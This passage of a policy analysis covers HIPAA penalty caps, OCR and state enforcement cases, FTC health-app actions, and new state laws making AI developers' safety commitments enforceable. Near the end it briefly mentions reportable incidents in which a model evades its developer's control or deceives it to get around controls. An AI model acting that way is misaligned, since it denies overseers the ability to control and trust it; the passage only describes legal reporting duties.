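As under the original law, a yearly cap limits the total for each requirement. If HHS treated the loss of the laptop with 10,000 patients' records as 10,000 improper disclosures with reasonable cause, the fine would come to $14.6 million even at the minimum of $1,461 each. The cap in the regulations cuts this to about $2.2 million, and the lower cap that HHS applies cuts it to $146,053, or less than $15 per patient. The cap resets each year, so a firm that broke one requirement over several years can owe several times as much.

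### A safeguard missing for 200 days

If the hospital goes without a required access control for 200 days in one calendar year, that counts as 200 violations of the same requirement.

| | One cap for all tiers | The lower caps of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable cause | $292,200 to $2,190,294 | $146,053 |
| Willful neglect, not corrected | $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 |

With reasonable cause, the minimum fine is 200 times $1,461, or $292,200. The maximum would be 200 times $73,011, or $14.6 million, but the single cap reduces it to $2,190,294. OCR can choose any amount from the minimum to that cap. Under the lower caps, even the minimum exceeds the limit, so the fine is $146,053 whatever daily amount OCR picks.

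With uncorrected willful neglect, the minimum is already $14.6 million before the cap. The hospital owes $2,190,294 under either system.

The lower caps tie penalties more closely to fault. OCR could fine both hospitals the same amount under the single cap, but under the lower caps the willfully neglectful hospital pays 15 times as much as the other.

They also weaken deterrence in the lower tiers. If the hospital saves $200,000 a year by going without the control, it saves about $110,000 in 200 days. Under the deterrence condition given earlier, a fine of $146,053 deters the hospital only if the chance of detection is above 75 percent, while a fine of $2,190,294 requires a chance of just over 5 percent.

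At the minimum daily rates, the hospital with reasonable cause reaches its lower cap on day 100, and the willfully neglectful one reaches its cap on day 30. After that, further delay adds nothing to the fine for that requirement until 1 January, when a new cap begins. If the same 200 days were split evenly between two calendar years, the hospital with reasonable cause would owe $292,106, twice what it would owe if they all fell in one year.

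### Why HHS lowered the caps

HHS has read the statute's yearly penalty caps in two ways. For each of the three lower tiers, Congress set the minimum penalty by citing one paragraph of the law and the maximum by citing another, and each paragraph had its own yearly cap. In 2009 HHS concluded that the highest cap, $1.5 million, applied to every tier. Some commenters objected that this made the lower caps of $25,000, $100,000 and $250,000 meaningless, but HHS kept its reading in its 2013 final rule.

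In April 2019, after a review by its lawyers, HHS decided that each tier should have its own annual cap after all. This reading also has a problem, because the lowest tier's maximum for a single violation was $50,000, twice its cap for the whole year. Congress drafted the provision so badly that some of its numbers have no effect under either reading. The 2019 reading fits better with grading penalties by fault, while the earlier one suits a law meant to make enforcement tougher.

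TeachPrivacy, a training company, complained that HHS had drastically reduced HIPAA fines through a quiet notice with an innocuous title. The notice isn't a binding rule, and HHS could withdraw it at any time. HHS said in 2019 that it expected to write the lower caps into its regulations, but in August 2026 the government's online copy of those regulations (eCFR, *Penalty adjustment and table*) still listed the single cap.

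Payments fell sharply after the change. OCR collected a record of almost $29 million in 2018 (JD Supra, 2019) and just over $2 million in 2022 (The HIPAA Journal, *HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Outlook*). The HIPAA Journal attributes this to the lower caps, but they can't explain the whole fall. A single $16 million settlement with the insurer Anthem made up more than half of the 2018 total. In late 2019 OCR also began pursuing providers that failed to give patients their records. These cases accounted for 43 of the next 65 payments, and most involved small firms.

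OCR can use the money it collects to fund enforcement, so the lower caps also reduce its funding. It has asked Congress to raise them partly for that reason. Higher caps would help a short-staffed office, but an agency that keeps its fines has a motive to pursue firms that can pay rather than firms that do the most harm.

### From finding to payment

Most violations end in corrective action without a payment. Two cases from the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) report for 2024, both from that year, show what can happen when OCR seeks more than corrective action.

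Gums Dental Care, a solo practice in Maryland, failed to give a patient complete copies of her own and her children's dental records. She complained in May 2019. OCR advised the practice on its duties and closed the case, but she still didn't get the records, so she complained again in August. This time OCR investigated, and in March 2022 it issued a notice proposing a $70,000 penalty. OCR has to state the tier and the circumstances behind the amount in such a notice. Two months after the notice, the practice first tried to provide the records.

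The practice also contested the penalty. An administrative law judge upheld the $70,000 penalty in September 2023, HHS's Departmental Appeals Board affirmed the decision in March 2024, and OCR made the penalty final that October. The patient had waited three years for her dentist to act, and the penalty became final more than five years after her first complaint. This is only one case, but it is a fair example of escalation, because advice had no effect and the practice responded within weeks of the proposed fine. It also suggests that OCR waited much too long to propose a fine.

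Solara Medical Supplies, a California company that provides medical supplies to people with diabetes, settled instead. In 2019 an intruder used a phishing attack to get into eight employees' email accounts, exposing the data of 114,007 people. Solara then sent 1,531 of its breach notices to the wrong addresses. OCR found that the company had not properly analysed its risks, had not done enough to reduce them, and had notified people late. In December 2024 Solara agreed to pay $3 million, analyse its risks again, draw up a plan to manage them, revise its policies and train its staff.

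A firm can also settle after asking for a hearing. Memorial Healthcare System in Florida requested one after OCR proposed a penalty over a patient's delayed records, then settled for $60,000 before the judge ruled. Of the nine penalties OCR imposed in 2024, only the dental practice's went to a hearing. Six of the other firms formally waived their right to one.

### What firms paid in 2024

OCR collected $9,944,612 from 22 cases in 2024, through 13 settlements and 9 civil money penalties. The average was about $452,000, but the three largest payments made up 57 percent of the total, and half of the firms paid less than $215,000. (OCR's report gives one payment, by Cascade Eye and Skin Centers, as $2.5 million. Its totals add up only if the figure was $250,000.)

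OCR completed 2,167 complaint investigations and compliance reviews that year. About 1 percent led to a payment, and payments averaged roughly $4,600 across all the cases. OCR found no violation in many of them, so it is fairer to count only the 1,333 cases in which firms took corrective action. About one in sixty of those firms paid anything.

Few payments came near the legal maximum. Many of the 22 firms had apparently broken several requirements, some for years, but only Solara paid more than the yearly cap for a single requirement, which was then about $2.1 million.

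These figures understate what enforcement costs a firm because they leave out new software, staff time, lawyers, and the reports it must send OCR during one to three years of monitoring. For a small clinic, these costs could easily exceed the payment. The cost of fixing violations adds little deterrence, as explained earlier, but monitoring and legal fees add more because a firm can avoid them by complying from the start.

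The totals also depend on which year each case is assigned to. The HIPAA Journal's *What are the Penalties for HIPAA Violations?* lists a $4.75 million settlement with Montefiore Medical Center under 2024. OCR's report assigns settlements to the year the firm signed and doesn't include Montefiore, whose settlement would have raised the 2024 total by almost half. OCR announced Solara's $3 million settlement in January 2025, so a count by announcement date would move it to that year. OCR also announced settlements in 2025 of $5,000 with the imaging provider Vision Upright MRI and $800,000 with the Florida health system BayCare.

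The amounts show little obvious pattern. Inmediata, a claims clearinghouse, left the records of about 1.6 million people on the open internet and paid $250,000, or 16 cents per person. Northeast Surgical Group paid $10,000 after an attack on the records of 15,298 patients. The solo dentist paid $70,000 over one family's records.

There may be good reasons for this. When OCR sets a penalty, it must consider how many people the violation affected, how long it lasted, what harm it did, and the firm's record and finances. The dentist had ignored earlier advice, and the surgical group may have had little money. But OCR's summaries of the 22 cases don't name the tier, so a reader can't tell whether greater fault led to larger payments. A hospital manager would learn little from them about what neglect would cost.

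### The MD Anderson case

Uneven penalties can also fail in court. The University of Texas MD Anderson Cancer Center lost data on more than 33,000 people in 2012 and 2013, when a thief took an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted USB drives went missing. HHS placed the violations in the reasonable-cause tier and imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, counted in two ways:

- *Failure to encrypt, by day.* HHS charged $2,000 a day for 674 days, or $1,348,000.
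- *Improper disclosure, by person.* There were so many patients that HHS reached the cap of $1.5 million in both years, for a total of $3 million.

The cancer center took the case to the federal Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit. By then HHS had lowered its caps, and it conceded that it could defend only $450,000. The new cap for this tier was $100,000 a year before adjustment for inflation. The $450,000 consisted of $250,000 for encryption ($100,000 for 2011, $100,000 for 2012, and $50,000 for the 25 days of 2013) and $200,000 for disclosure ($100,000 for each of two years).

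In January 2021 the court threw out the whole penalty. It held that the rule required MD Anderson to have a mechanism for encrypting data, which it had, but didn't require the mechanism to work on every device. It also held that "disclosing" data takes a deliberate act, so losing data to a thief doesn't count. The court added that HHS had fined MD Anderson but not similar firms with comparable losses, and that the penalty exceeded the cap.

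The first two points are lessons in drafting rules. If legislators want every laptop encrypted, the rule should explicitly require it. The third matters more for a regulator that fines one firm in sixty, because almost any firm it fines can point to others that did something similar and weren't fined. To defend its choice, the regulator needs to publish its reasons, including the degree of fault it found in each case.

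The ruling may have made OCR more cautious for a while. The HIPAA Journal counted 37 enforcement actions with payments between the decision and February 2023, and only four concerned Security Rule failures linked to breaches. But OCR was short of staff and concentrating on patients' access to records then, so it might have brought few security cases anyway. Any such effect had faded by 2024, when 15 of the year's 22 payments involved the Security Rule. In 14 of those 15, OCR found that the firm had no adequate risk analysis. This is a sensible violation to pursue after MD Anderson, because OCR can ask a firm to produce a thorough analysis without having to argue about what counts as disclosure.

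### Credit for good security

Congress softened the penalties in another way in January 2021, nine days before the MD Anderson ruling, by amending the HITECH Act. HHS must now consider whether a firm had "recognized security practices" in place for the previous 12 months, such as following the cybersecurity standards of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. A firm that can prove it had them may get a smaller fine, a shorter audit or easier settlement terms. HHS can't increase a fine because a firm lacks such practices.

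The amendment fills a gap in the tiers, which depend on what a firm knew and how soon it fixed a violation. A hospital that has spent years on good security may still suffer a breach, and the amendment gives it some credit for the effort. But a hospital can also adopt a recognized standard on paper and ignore it in practice, like the symbolic adopters that Angst and colleagues described. OCR should therefore ask for evidence of use, such as access logs and test results from throughout the year, so that firms don't get the discount for paperwork alone.

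### Whether HHS can impose fines without a jury

A more basic legal challenge is that firms contesting a HIPAA penalty never get a jury. Their cases go to a judge and then an appeals board, both within HHS. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't use its own judges to fine a fund manager for fraud. The Seventh Amendment entitled the defendant to a jury because the fine was meant to punish and deter, and the charge closely resembled the fraud claims that courts had long tried.

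Lawyers disagree about how many agencies this affects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that more than 200 statutes let agencies impose civil penalties. But the majority left in place *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 decision that let an agency penalise workplace safety violations without a jury because the safety rules created duties that traditional lawsuits had never covered. In 2025 one appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission fine against AT&T over customers' location data, while another upheld a similar fine against Verizon.

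HIPAA violations could fall on either side of this line. The duty to analyse security risks resembles a technical safety rule, and no traditional lawsuit covered it. Revealing a patient's secrets is closer to the traditional claim of breach of confidence, so a penalty for that seems more open to challenge. If courts did apply *Jarkesy* to HIPAA, HHS would have to prove contested cases to a jury, and Congress might first have to create a procedure for doing so. Few firms contest their penalties now, but more might if they thought HHS would accept a smaller settlement to avoid a trial.

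### When a fine becomes a price

Even a lawful and predictable fine can have the wrong effect if firms treat it as a fee. In an experiment published in 2000, the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres, some of which introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups increased at those centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping the staff waiting, but after the fine was introduced felt they were paying for the extra time.

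Hospitals differ from parents, and the pollution studies described earlier found that fines reduced violations. The danger is probably greatest when a fine is small, predictable and free of blame. The lower HIPAA caps come close to this. A hospital in the reasonable-cause tier that has passed day 100 can leave its files open for the rest of the year without any further fine for that requirement.

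A larger fine helps only if it keeps growing while the firm delays. HHS already enforces a penalty like this against drug makers. A drug maker that keeps violating certain safety requirements after a written notice faces a fine of up to $377,701 for the first 30 days. The maximum doubles for each further 30 days until it reaches about $1.5 million per period, with an overall limit of $15.1 million. After 180 days, the drug maker could owe about $7.2 million, while the willfully neglectful hospital's fine would have stopped growing on day 30, at $2.2 million.

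OCR wants the power to seek injunctions with the Justice Department, which would avoid the problem of setting a price for violations. A hospital that disobeyed an injunction would be in contempt of court, and the judge could impose fines that rose until it complied. HIPAA's caps wouldn't limit those fines. *Jarkesy* wouldn't bar the injunctions either, because the Seventh Amendment doesn't give a defendant a jury when the government asks only for an injunction.

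Even with court orders, OCR would still need fines. A court order takes lawyers' time and, like corrective action, works only after OCR has found a violation and lets the firm keep what it saved by not complying. OCR could use fines to deter violations, and court orders against firms that have reached the cap on their fines and still haven't fixed the problem.

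## Giving other authorities the power to enforce

OCR is still asking Congress for the power to seek injunctions, but state attorneys general have had that power since 2009. The HITECH Act lets them sue when a HIPAA violation harms or threatens people in their state. If OCR lacks the time to pursue the hospital that lets all its staff open every patient's file, the state can take the hospital to court.

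### What the HITECH Act lets states do

The U.S. Code's *General penalty for failure to comply with requirements and standards* allows a state attorney general to sue in federal district court on behalf of residents, for an injunction or for damages. Damages are capped at $100 per violation and $25,000 per calendar year for violations of the same requirement. If the state wins, the court may also order the violator to pay the state's legal costs.

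The same limits applied to HHS before 2009. The hospital that saved about $110,000 by going without access controls for 200 days would owe the state at most $20,000, so it would profit even if the state were certain to catch it. An injunction would at least stop it from saving any more.

The Act also coordinates state and federal enforcement. Where feasible, a state must notify HHS in writing before it sues. HHS may join the case, argue any point in it and appeal. A state can't sue under HIPAA while HHS has a penalty action pending over the same violation. The exemption for violations that a firm corrects in time and that don't involve willful neglect also covers damages sought by states. The Act leaves attorneys general all their powers under state law, which many of them have preferred to use.

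### The first three cases

In May 2009 a portable hard drive disappeared from an office of the insurer Health Net in Shelton, Connecticut. It held unencrypted medical and financial records of 1.5 million people, about half a million of them in Connecticut, and the company took six months to notify anyone. Richard Blumenthal, the state's attorney general, sued Health Net in January 2010. According to InfoLawGroup's *Health Net Agrees to $250,000 Fine and "Corrective Action Plan"* (2010), he alleged twelve kinds of HIPAA violation and added claims under state trade practices and data breach laws.

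Health Net settled that July for $250,000, which *Attorney General Announces Health Net Settlement Involving Massive Security Breach* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2010) describes as statutory damages. It also agreed to encrypt all its laptops and desktops, and to pay another $500,000 if someone turned out to have misused the data. The $250,000 was small next to the more than $7 million the company had already spent investigating the loss and notifying members. Part of that $7 million went to re-creating the drive, because nobody had kept a log of what was on it.

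Vermont sued over the same drive, which held the records of 525 Vermonters. In January 2011 Health Net agreed to pay $55,000, submit to a security audit and send the state reports for two years, according to VermontBiz. That comes to about $105 per affected resident, compared with less than 50 cents in Connecticut.

Indiana sued the insurer WellPoint, whose website had exposed the data of 32,000 residents, but under a state law that requires companies to disclose breaches without unreasonable delay. It asked for $300,000 (Health Data Management's *Indiana AG Sues WellPoint for Breach*) and settled for $100,000 in July 2011. WellPoint also had to admit breaking the law, which firms that settle with OCR usually avoid. The attorney general's office sent warning letters to 47 other companies that had been slow to report breaches (Proskauer's *You, Not the Newspapers, Should Report a Breach* (2011)).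 Such warnings are more believable when recipients can read about a company that has just paid.

### From a few cases to multistate settlements

By late 2011, only the attorneys general of Connecticut and Vermont had used their new power to enforce HIPAA. OCR had held four two-day seminars that year to teach state lawyers how to use it. The Center for Public Integrity's *State attorneys general not leaping to embrace HIPAA enforcement* gives several reasons: the law was new, the recession had cut state budgets, the federal government gave states no money for HIPAA cases, and the damages were low. Deven McGraw of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked whether a state short of money would spend it on cases worth so little when it could "catch bigger fish".

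The HIPAA Journal's *HIPAA Enforcement by State Attorneys General* counts 11 settlements from 2010 to 2015, five of them in Massachusetts. The count includes Indiana's settlement, although Indiana had sued under state law. The settlements totaled about $4.2 million, of which $2.5 million was a single payment in Minnesota.

States later began to work on cases together. In 2019, 30 of them settled with the insurer Premera Blue Cross for $10 million. In 2023, 49 states and the District of Columbia obtained $49.5 million from Blackbaud, a software company hit by a ransomware attack. A small state can join such a case at little cost, while a few large offices run the investigation.

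Having many states act together doesn't help against a firm with no money, though. In 2021, 41 attorneys general agreed to a $21 million penalty with American Medical Collection Agency, a debt collector that had lost the data of 21 million people. The breach had already bankrupted the company, so the states suspended the penalty. The company will owe the money only if it breaks the settlement's other terms.

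State enforcement has since dropped sharply. The HIPAA Journal lists 16 actions in 2023, nine in 2024 and one in 2025, when New York collected $500,000 from Orthopedics NY over a breach that affected 656,086 people. In 2026 Massachusetts and Connecticut settled with Comstar, an ambulance billing company, for $515,000.

These lists leave out some health-data cases because HIPAA doesn't cover the companies involved. In July 2025, for example, California reached a $1.55 million settlement with the health website Healthline under the state's consumer privacy law. The state alleged that Healthline had given advertisers the titles of articles people read, which could suggest that a reader had a particular disease.

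### Two settlements over one breach

The insurer Anthem disclosed in February 2015 that attackers had accessed the records of 78.8 million people. OCR learned of the attack from news reports and Anthem's website, and opened a compliance review a month before it received the company's formal notice. HHS's *Resolution Agreement* (2018) alleges five violations, including an inadequate risk analysis and weak access controls. Anthem paid $16 million without admitting liability. It also agreed to two years of monitoring, during which it had to redo its risk analysis and rewrite its policies on access and on reviewing system activity, subject to OCR's approval.

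Two years later, Anthem settled with 42 states and the District of Columbia for $39.5 million, and separately with California for $8.7 million. The states' security terms were more specific than OCR's. *Connecticut Leads $39.5 Million Multistate Settlement Over 2014 Anthem Data Breach* (2020), from the Connecticut Attorney General's Office, lists two-factor authentication, encryption, penetration testing (simulated attacks) and regular security reports to the board. Outside assessors would also check Anthem's security for three years. OCR's monitoring was due to end within weeks, so the states in effect extended the oversight.

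States have collected more than OCR in several other cases where both acted on the same breach. The amounts below come from The HIPAA Journal's list of state cases and its *HIPAA Violation Fines*.

| Firm | Paid to OCR | Paid to states |
|---|---|---|
| Anthem | $16 million (2018) | $48.2 million (2020) |
| Premera Blue Cross | $6.85 million (2020) | $10 million (2019) |
| CHSPSC, a hospital services company | $2.3 million (2020) | $5 million (2020) |
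| Inmediata | $250,000 (2024) | $1.4 million (2023) |
| Comstar | $75,000 (2025) | $515,000 (2026) |

States don't always collect more than OCR. Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, paid the state $2 million and OCR $3 million. But where states did collect more, HIPAA damages alone probably couldn't have produced their totals. If the 43 authorities in the joint Anthem settlement had claimed only for the five violations OCR alleged, over the two calendar years the attack spanned, they could have won at most $10.75 million, even if each authority had its own cap. That is just over a quarter of what Anthem paid them.

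### Why states use their own laws

Claims under state law are often easier to win and can bring higher penalties, according to The HIPAA Journal. Every state has a consumer protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, and penalties range from $1,000 to $50,000 per violation. Connecticut's law allows up to $5,000 per willful violation. If a court counted each of the 10,000 patients whose data was on the lost laptop as a separate willful violation, the maximum penalty would be $50 million, compared with a cap of $25,000 for the same loss under the HITECH Act.

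State law also gives attorneys general better tools for investigation than the HITECH Act does. The National Association of Attorneys General's chapter *Consumer Protection* (2021) explains that most attorneys general can demand evidence before they sue. Many can require documents and sworn statements, and they can settle without filing a complaint. The HITECH Act only gave them the right to sue in federal court, which doesn't help much when a state doesn't yet know what happened inside a hospital.

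Few states have relied on HIPAA itself. In 2019, 16 states obtained $900,000 from Medical Informatics Engineering, a medical software company. They had gone to federal court under HIPAA, which Manatt's *State Attorneys General Focus on Consumer Protection in Healthcare* called an "unusual step."

A legislator who wants a second enforcer should therefore give it the same penalties as the first and the power to demand evidence. Otherwise its authority may go unused where no other law covers the same conduct. State consumer and breach laws already covered hospitals and insurers, so the low HIPAA damages did less harm than they might have, but a duty with no equivalent in state law would lack that backup.

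Legislators should also specify how the new law affects existing ones. The HITECH Act preserved state powers, but the American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 federal privacy bill that Congress didn't pass, would have stopped states from basing consumer protection claims on violations of it. Attorneys general objected in a letter quoted by Alder, The HIPAA Journal's editor, because conduct that violates federal law can ordinarily also violate state consumer law.

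### Health apps and the Federal Trade Commission

Most health apps fall outside HIPAA because the companies behind them aren't providers, insurers or contractors to either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, can act against these companies if they deceive users. The HITECH Act also led to an FTC rule that requires companies holding personal health records outside HIPAA to report breaches.

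The FTC first enforced that rule in February 2023, more than 13 years after issuing it. It alleged that GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and online medical appointments, had promised not to share users' health information with advertisers and then sent it to Facebook, Google and others. The FTC treated the sharing itself as a breach because users hadn't authorized it, and alleged that GoodRx had broken the rule by not reporting it. The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising. The rule mattered because it allowed a civil penalty, which the FTC generally can't impose for a first act of deception.

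Similar cases followed. In 2023 the counselling service BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million to its customers, and the ovulation app Premom paid a $100,000 penalty to the FTC and another $100,000 to Connecticut, Oregon and the District of Columbia. In 2024 the telehealth company Cerebral agreed to pay more than $7 million over its data sharing and cancellation practices. The FTC also amended the rule that year to make clear that it covers health apps.

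The FTC mostly covers companies that OCR can't reach. OCR also covers many hospitals that the FTC can't reach, because the FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices doesn't extend to most non-profit organisations.

### Criminal referrals

OCR can refer a case to the Justice Department if someone knowingly obtained or disclosed patient information in violation of HIPAA. The maximum sentence is a year in prison and a $50,000 fine. It rises to five years and $100,000 if the offender used false pretences, and to ten years and $250,000 if the offender meant to profit from the information or harm someone with it. OCR referred 35 cases in 2009 and 2010, while about 7,500 complaints from those two years warranted an inquiry.

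In 2009 Congress also closed a gap between civil and criminal enforcement. The original law exempted conduct punishable as a crime from civil penalties even if prosecutors never brought charges, so a clerk who sold patients' records could escape both kinds of penalty. HHS can now impose a civil penalty unless a court has already imposed a criminal one for the same act, and the same rule applies to damages sought by states.

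### Is it better to have several enforcers?

The best argument for having several enforcers is that one may be active when another isn't. State offices have their own budgets, so they can keep working while OCR loses investigators. The HIPAA Journal lists 16 state actions and 13 federal payments for 2023, and one state action and 14 federal payments for 2025, not counting six settlements from the previous year that OCR announced in January 2025. Nobody planned this, and both could be inactive in the same year, but that's less likely than one being inactive.

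A second enforcer can also raise the chance of detection, but only if it finds violations the first would miss. Suppose OCR and the state each have a 2 percent chance of catching the hospital that saves $200,000. If their chances are independent, the combined chance is almost 4 percent, and the penalty needed to deter the hospital falls from $10 million to about $5 million. But most state cases begin with a large breach that OCR already knows about. If both follow the same breach reports, the chance stays near 2 percent, and the second enforcer only increases what the hospital pays if it is caught.

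One exception is Indiana's case against Westend Dental, settled for $350,000 in 2024. It began when a patient couldn't get a copy of her records. The practice had suffered a hacking incident and never reported it. A state office that follows up complaints like this one can uncover unreported incidents, which a bigger fine from OCR would not do.

Businesses object that they pay several times for one mistake. Four months after Health Net settled with Connecticut's attorney general, the state's insurance commissioner fined it $375,000 over the same hard drive, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Connecticut Fines Health Net $375,000 for Data Breach* (2010). Including the attorney general's settlement and $55,000 to Vermont, Health Net paid $680,000, more than half of it to an authority that the HITECH Act's coordination rules don't cover. Those rules are also weak, because they block only state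 suits under HIPAA, and only while a federal penalty action is pending. OCR settles most of its cases without bringing such an action.

A company that pays penalties to two enforcers for the same conduct isn't necessarily paying too much. Anthem's federal settlement came to about 20 cents per person affected, and the state settlements added about 60 cents. If each penalty is too small to deter anyone, several together may be closer to the right amount. Legislators can still prevent excessive totals by requiring each enforcer to take earlier payments into account. Anthem's agreement with OCR similarly requires OCR to subtract the $16 million from any later penalty for the same conduct. Requiring one agency to subtract everything paid to another would go too far, though, because the second agency would have little reason to bring a case.

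Conflicting demands seem to burden firms less than having to answer the same questions for several investigators and send each of them reports. Avalon Healthcare took ten months to tell people about a breach, when HIPAA allowed 60 days and Oregon 45. A firm can comply with both deadlines by meeting the shorter one. Multistate investigations reduce the repeated work, as do rules that let agencies share evidence. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation of one such rule, which lets HHS pass information from its investigations to state attorneys general and the FTC. Enforcers could also agree on one outside assessor and all accept that assessor's report.

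It is harder to stop attorneys general from choosing cases for political gain. Most are elected, and Blumenthal won a seat in the US Senate a few months after the Health Net settlement. Michael Kline, a health lawyer, told the Center for Public Integrity that attorneys general could win recognition by going after "big bad faceless insurance companies". In *Unfair Practices, Unfair Enforcement* (2020), the Institute for Legal Reform, an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, also criticizes private lawyers who represent states and multiply penalties by counting one act as many violations. Silverman and Wilson criticize attorneys general's enforcement powers in *State Attorney General Enforcement of Unfair or Deceptive Acts and Practices Laws*, but accept that most use them responsibly.

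HHS has the right to join a state's case, so it can object if the case is weak or unfair. Legislators can also require the reasons for each penalty to be published, and can bar private lawyers from taking a share of the penalty. But no one can make an attorney general bring a case that voters won't notice. A hospital that has left its files unsecured for years without a known breach is unlikely to make the news, and each state's attorney general can assume that another state will deal with it.

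## Turning AI developers' voluntary commitments into enforceable duties

Under HIPAA, state attorneys general back up a federal regulator. No federal regulator enforces the new state laws on the most advanced AI models, so the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois have to seek the main penalties themselves. Much of what they will enforce began as voluntary commitments by AI companies.

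Suppose a developer has promised not to release any new model until it has tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. A rival is about to launch, so the developer skips the tests and releases its model a month early. Nobody outside the company knows that it skipped them. Whether this breaks any law depends on when and where it happens.

### Promises without a regulator

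In July 2023 seven AI companies committed to the White House that they would, among other things, test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Other companies, including Apple, made the commitments later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on a rubric, using public information about what they had done. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, took the top six places with at least 60 percent each.

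These scores partly measure how much a company publishes. If a company guards its model weights well but says nothing about it, an outside scorer can't give it credit. The commitments also often left unclear what a company had to do to keep them, and the White House set up no way to monitor them. During HIPAA's voluntary years, HHS at least received complaints and could investigate them.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a document saying how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. They also promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The public can check whether a company has published a framework, but not whether its staff follow it.

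A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

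A serious argument for the change is that a developer that pauses alone may only lose its lead to a less careful rival. But developers are also most tempted to skip safeguards in a close race, so the pledge no longer applies when it would have mattered most. A law that binds all competitors would remove much of the reason to abandon the pledge.

The latest promises are in the White House accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

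### How a promise becomes a duty

California was the first state to attach penalties to AI developers' voluntary commitments. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), begins by noting that the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them report enough.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on "large" ones, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. For the developer in the example, the law would work like this:

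1. The developer must publish a framework that covers ten topics, including how it tests for dangerous capabilities, when it brings in outside evaluators and how it secures its model weights. It must then comply with that framework, so skipping the promised tests is a violation.
2. When it releases the model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results. If it admits that it has no results, it reveals the first violation.
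3. If it claims to have done the tests, it breaks a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

The framework must cover only "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A developer that breaks a promise about its customers' data would usually answer for it under another law.

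New York and Illinois followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these laws as using the same core template. The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task.

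| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 | August 2025; Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
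| What developers publish | Framework; report with each new model | Same, with the framework "in detail" | Same as California, plus the audit report with redactions | Summary of training content |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Who seeks or imposes the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
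| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws rely mainly on a developer's own account of what it will do. Under the EU Act, a provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model and reduce its risks, even if it has never promised to. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

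### What the state laws leave out

The state laws require a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less to publish a basic report on each new model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty sections of all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one faces no civil penalty under these laws for breaching those duties. An attorney general could perhaps use another law against it.

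The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has to report the theft of its model weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The developer has to report an incident that has caused no harm in only one case, when a model deceives it to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A hospital, by contrast, generally has to report the theft of unencrypted patient records before anyone has misused them.

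California's legislators made late changes to SB 53 that limited certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually result in harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. This spares developers from reporting trivial events, but the state may not hear about a near miss.

HIPAA gives firms not guilty of willful neglect a set period in which to correct a violation and avoid the penalty. None of the three laws does this, though an attorney general can still choose to send a warning first. Fines under these laws depend on the severity of the violation and, in New York and Illinois, on whether it is the developer's first, but not on what managers knew. A developer that deliberately skipped its tests could therefore face the same maximum as one whose staff forgot a deadline, although a court might well treat the deliberate violation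 as more severe.

New York and Illinois have funded oversight better than Congress did with HIPAA. Both states charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the law, so the responsible office depends less on the yearly budget than OCR does. New York's office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services, can also adopt regulations, including new reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore close some of the gaps without waiting for the legislature.

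### The yearly audit in Illinois

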